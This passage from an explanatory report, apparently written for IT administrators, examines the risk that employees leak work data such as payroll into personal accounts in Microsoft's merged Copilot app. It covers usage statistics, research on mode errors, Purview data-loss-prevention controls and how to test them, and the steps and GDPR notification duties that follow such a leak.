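| Akamai | AI conversations on LayerX's platform | 47.11% ran under a personal identity | Over 60% in consumer Copilot; 9.45% in Microsoft 365 Copilot |

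Harmonic's data seems to come from only about 19 organisations, since Harmonic reports a total of 658 hours of AI use a day and an average of 34.6 hours per organisation. An AI model sorted the conversations into work and personal, and the 80.2 percent figure excludes those it found ambiguous. Harmonic also notes that some free Copilot accounts may carry a corporate identity.

Netskope's figures are the most useful for judging the merger because they show how many people use both kinds of account, and these people are the most likely to choose the wrong one in an app that holds both. That group grew from 4 to 9 percent of AI users during 2025. In Europe it grew from 7 to 15 percent, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*.

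The same figures also give the reply some support. At the start, 78 percent used personal apps and 4 percent used both kinds, so 74 percent used only personal ones. By the end, that share had fallen to 38 percent, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation had risen from 25 to 62 percent. Many people apparently do move to a work tool when they have one, although the figures don't show why.

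Gartner's 88 percent seems to contradict this. In Netskope's data, only about one in seven people with a managed account also used a personal one (9 out of 62). Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Gartner asked people about any personal tool they used for business, which could include an app on their own phone, while Netskope can count only the traffic it monitors. The true figure could easily be between the two.

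None of these sources separates accidents from deliberate choices, although the objection to the merged app is mainly about accidents. Harmonic suggests that people use whatever AI is already open. In research that Microsoft published in the UK in October 2025, 41 percent of employees who used unapproved tools said they were used to them in their personal lives. If habit matters this much, the account that Ruth last used could matter more than the firm's written rules.

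LayerX detected employees sharing sensitive material in 8.31 percent of conversations in consumer Copilot and 3.65 percent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, PPC Land reported. Financial data, including payroll, appeared in 0.96 percent of conversations across all AI tools. People may use the two Copilot products for different tasks, so the lower rate in Microsoft 365 Copilot doesn't prove that a work account makes them more careful. But if the rate for personal Copilot rose well above 8.31 percent after the merger, that would lend some support to Office Watch's objection.

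### Whether colours and labels prevent mistakes

In its August notice, Microsoft cites no test of whether the new background colours and "Work" label prevent mistakes. Older research on similar problems suggests that these signs will help some people but many others will miss them.

Designers call this kind of slip a mode error, which means a person does the right thing while the program is in the wrong state. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton studied it in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992). Their volunteers used a text editor that treated the same keys as text or commands, depending on its mode. A visual signal reduced errors, but a foot pedal for changing mode reduced them more. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to hold down worked better than one that stayed down by itself.

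The Copilot app works like the second kind of pedal. When Ruth switches to her personal account at lunch, it stays active until she switches back, even if she forgets. The background colour is there to remind her which account is active, but she doesn't have to do anything that would help her remember.

People are also bad at noticing when a familiar sign is missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija, Ozment and Fischer asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary tasks online while removing signs that the site was safe. Of the 25 who used their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords after the picture identifying the bank's site had disappeared.

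This is a problem for the "Work" label, the green shield and the branded footer. All three appear only with a work or school account, so Ruth would have to notice that they are missing to realise she is in her personal chat. The colour is probably the better sign, because it changes instead of disappearing. These results are only a rough guide, since a fake bank page isn't the same as a real app with the wrong account open, but they are still a good reason for a firm not to rely on the label alone to protect its payroll.

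### How material gets across and what can stop it

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content, such as bank account numbers, and then warns the user, blocks the action or records it. Microsoft sells several forms under the Purview name, and each covers different routes that content can take.

| Route into a personal chat | Control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting text into Copilot in a browser | A device rule for pasting into listed websites can warn, block or record | Probably can't tell a work chat from a personal one at the same address |
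| Typing a prompt in Edge | An Edge for Business rule can block or record it | Macs, phones and possibly the merged app |
| Uploading a file in a browser | The Edge rule, or a device rule for uploads to listed websites | Files on devices the firm doesn't manage |
| Copying from a file into the desktop app | A device rule for the clipboard can warn, block or record | Text that someone retypes |
| Opening a file from the desktop app | A device rule for restricted apps | The difference between accounts, so it could affect work chat too |
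| Sending a file to private email or storage, then connecting that to Copilot | Rules for outgoing email and for uploads to personal storage | Files that are already there |
| Photographing the screen with a private phone | None of these | Everything |

The route through private email or storage is easy to overlook because the file may reach Copilot weeks after it leaves the firm. Suppose Ruth emails a spreadsheet to her private address to finish at home. If she has connected that mailbox to her personal Copilot, an ordinary question about her email could bring up the firm's figures. Daniel's best chance to stop this is when she sends the file, because he can't control what she connects to her own account.

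#### Rules for pasting into websites

The largest gap is that work and personal chat share a web address, as Fowler found. According to Microsoft's instructions for the paste rule, administrators list websites and choose what happens when someone pastes sensitive content into them. Such a rule therefore probably treats Ruth's two accounts the same way. If Daniel blocks the pasting of bank details at that address, he would also block it in the protected chat.

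He might accept that, since few people need to put bank details in any chat. He could also choose "Block with override", which stops the paste but lets the user continue after a warning. This works well for accidents, because someone who is in the wrong account by mistake needs only a moment to notice. It does much less to stop someone who chose the personal account on purpose.

The paste rule works in Edge, Chrome and Firefox on Windows and Macs, and in Safari on Macs. On Windows, Chrome and Firefox need a Purview extension. The rule checks the pasted text, so it can catch payroll details even if the original file has no confidential label.

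#### Rules in Edge for Business

Edge for Business has a separate control for consumer AI services. In a video transcript, Microsoft shows it blocking a typed prompt when the user presses submit, which a paste rule can't do. Microsoft also gives an example close to Ruth's job: a firm stops its finance team from sending bank account and SWIFT numbers to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or Microsoft Copilot, and emails the security team about every match.

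This control could in principle tell the accounts apart, because it applies only to the consumer version of Copilot. But Microsoft described it that way in June 2026, when the consumer version still had its own app and address. Daniel has to test whether the control recognises a personal account at the shared address.

It works only on Windows 10 and 11 computers that the firm manages through Intune, and Microsoft charges for it by use. When an administrator sets it to block, it also stops people from opening the listed AI services in unprotected browsers, so Ruth couldn't get around it by switching to Chrome.

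#### Rules for the desktop app

The browser rules may not apply to the desktop app, because it is a separate program. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes two controls that don't depend on the browser, but both have drawbacks.

The clipboard rule stops people from copying out of a protected file. If Daniel blocks copying from the payroll spreadsheet, Ruth can't paste its contents into her personal chat. She also can't paste a total into an unprotected letter, because the rule allows copying only within protected files. The other control is a list of restricted apps that can't open protected files. Daniel could add copilotapp.exe, but Ruth also uses that program for work chat.

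Administrators could also wrongly rely on Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) for Copilot, which does not cover personal accounts. Microsoft (2025) announced that the feature would stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from using sensitive data in prompts, with general release from late March 2026. It protects work accounts, where the firm's contract already applies.

If work Copilot refuses a payroll question, Ruth may be tempted to try her personal account. Organisations can now change the link in the message users see when DLP stops Copilot from using a document, according to *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026). Daniel could link to a short page on how to get the job done, and ask staff there not to move the question to a personal chat.

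#### Testing the rules

Daniel can try Purview for 90 days before he buys anything, because Microsoft offers that trial to customers without E5 and his firm has Business Standard. He should make a spreadsheet of invented employees and bank numbers, then try both pasting and uploading it in Edge, Chrome and the desktop app. Doing this with one personal and one work test account makes 12 tests. Microsoft says a changed rule usually takes about an hour to reach devices, so a failure in the first few minutes may only mean that the rule hasn't arrived yet.

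The results will probably differ between apps. If the personal account works in the desktop app but not in Edge, he could remove the desktop app from the few computers that handle payroll and leave it on the others. If he wants no personal accounts on those computers, tenant restrictions are simpler.

### When a payroll file reaches a personal chat

Suppose Ruth pastes the month's payroll into Copilot, including the names, salaries and bank details of all 200 staff, and asks it to check the overtime. Five minutes later, she notices the background colour and realises she is still in her personal account from the evening before.

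#### The first hour

She should stop using the chat and call Daniel straight away. He needs to know which file she pasted and when, which account and device she used, and whether anyone else can open that account. She should write this down without making another copy of the payroll, so she shouldn't take a screenshot of the whole chat.

She should then delete the material, once Daniel has agreed. It is worth waiting a few minutes for his agreement because the firm may later have to show what happened. If a court case already requires the firm to preserve records, it needs legal advice before she deletes anything. Otherwise, there is no reason to leave the payroll there for the rest of the day.

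Deleting the chat may not be enough. Ruth should check four places:

1. The chat itself, which she deletes from the list in the app.
2. Her OneDrive, if she attached the spreadsheet or Copilot made a new file from it. She should also empty the recycle bin, where OneDrive keeps deleted files for a while.
3. Copilot's saved memories, in case it has kept a detail such as a colleague's salary.
4. Any copies on her own devices, for example a file that OneDrive has synced to her home laptop.

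#### What the firm can see, keep and demand

The firm's Copilot records won't include the chat, but if Daniel had already set up device DLP, he may have a record from the laptop. For an audited action, Microsoft can log details including the user, device, time, file name and application. If evidence collection is on, it can also save the content that triggered the rule. That would give Daniel another copy of the payroll, and he should limit who can open it.

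Some of this logging happens without a specific rule. While the setting "Always audit file activity for devices" is on, Microsoft can record activity on every Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and CSV file on a computer connected to the service. A firm should tell its staff about this before an incident, and may have a legal duty to do so.

Without device DLP, Daniel may have only a record that Ruth opened the file. The firm then depends on her to say what happened, so punishing people who report mistakes quickly would be unwise.

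Daniel can ask Ruth to delete the payroll and confirm in writing that she has. He can't open her personal account through the firm's tools, and he shouldn't ask for her password, because it would also expose her private chats and files. He might ask her to show him the empty chat list and OneDrive folder. Whether the firm can insist on more, or discipline her, depends on her contract and local employment law. If she refused to cooperate, the firm might need a court order.

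#### What may remain with Microsoft

Ruth can remove what she sees in her account, but she can't prove that Microsoft has no other copy, because personal chats have no fixed retention period. Someone at Microsoft may also have reviewed the chat, though the company promises not to train foundation models on it.

The firm's contract doesn't cover Ruth's personal account, so she would probably have to request any deletion herself through Microsoft's privacy channels. Daniel can help her write the request and should keep Microsoft's reply with his notes on the incident.

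#### When the firm may have to notify someone

If the firm is in the EU or the UK, the incident may be a personal data breach, which includes any unauthorised disclosure caused by a security failure. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said it had received several breach notifications after employees put personal data, such as patients' or customers' details, into AI chatbots.

Under the EU and UK data protection laws, both called the GDPR, the firm has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the firm counts from 10:05 on Tuesday, when Ruth noticed, it has until 10:05 on Friday. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. If the risk to staff is high, it also has to tell them without undue delay.

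The risk in Ruth's case is probably low because she reported the mistake within minutes, deleted the chat within the hour, and is the only person who uses her account. Daniel should still get advice on the first day because the mistake involved bank details for 200 people. If he decides not to notify the regulator, he has to record the incident and should write down his reasons.

The answer would change if Ruth had shared a link to the chat, if someone had broken into her account, or if she had waited three weeks to mention it. In any of those cases, the firm should expect to notify the regulator, and probably the staff too, so that they can watch their bank accounts.

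In the United States, the rules on reporting exposed data vary by state and often depend on which details were exposed and who obtained them. Exposing a name with a bank account or Social Security number can matter more than exposing a salary. The firm should also check its contracts, because a client or payroll provider may require notice sooner than the law does.
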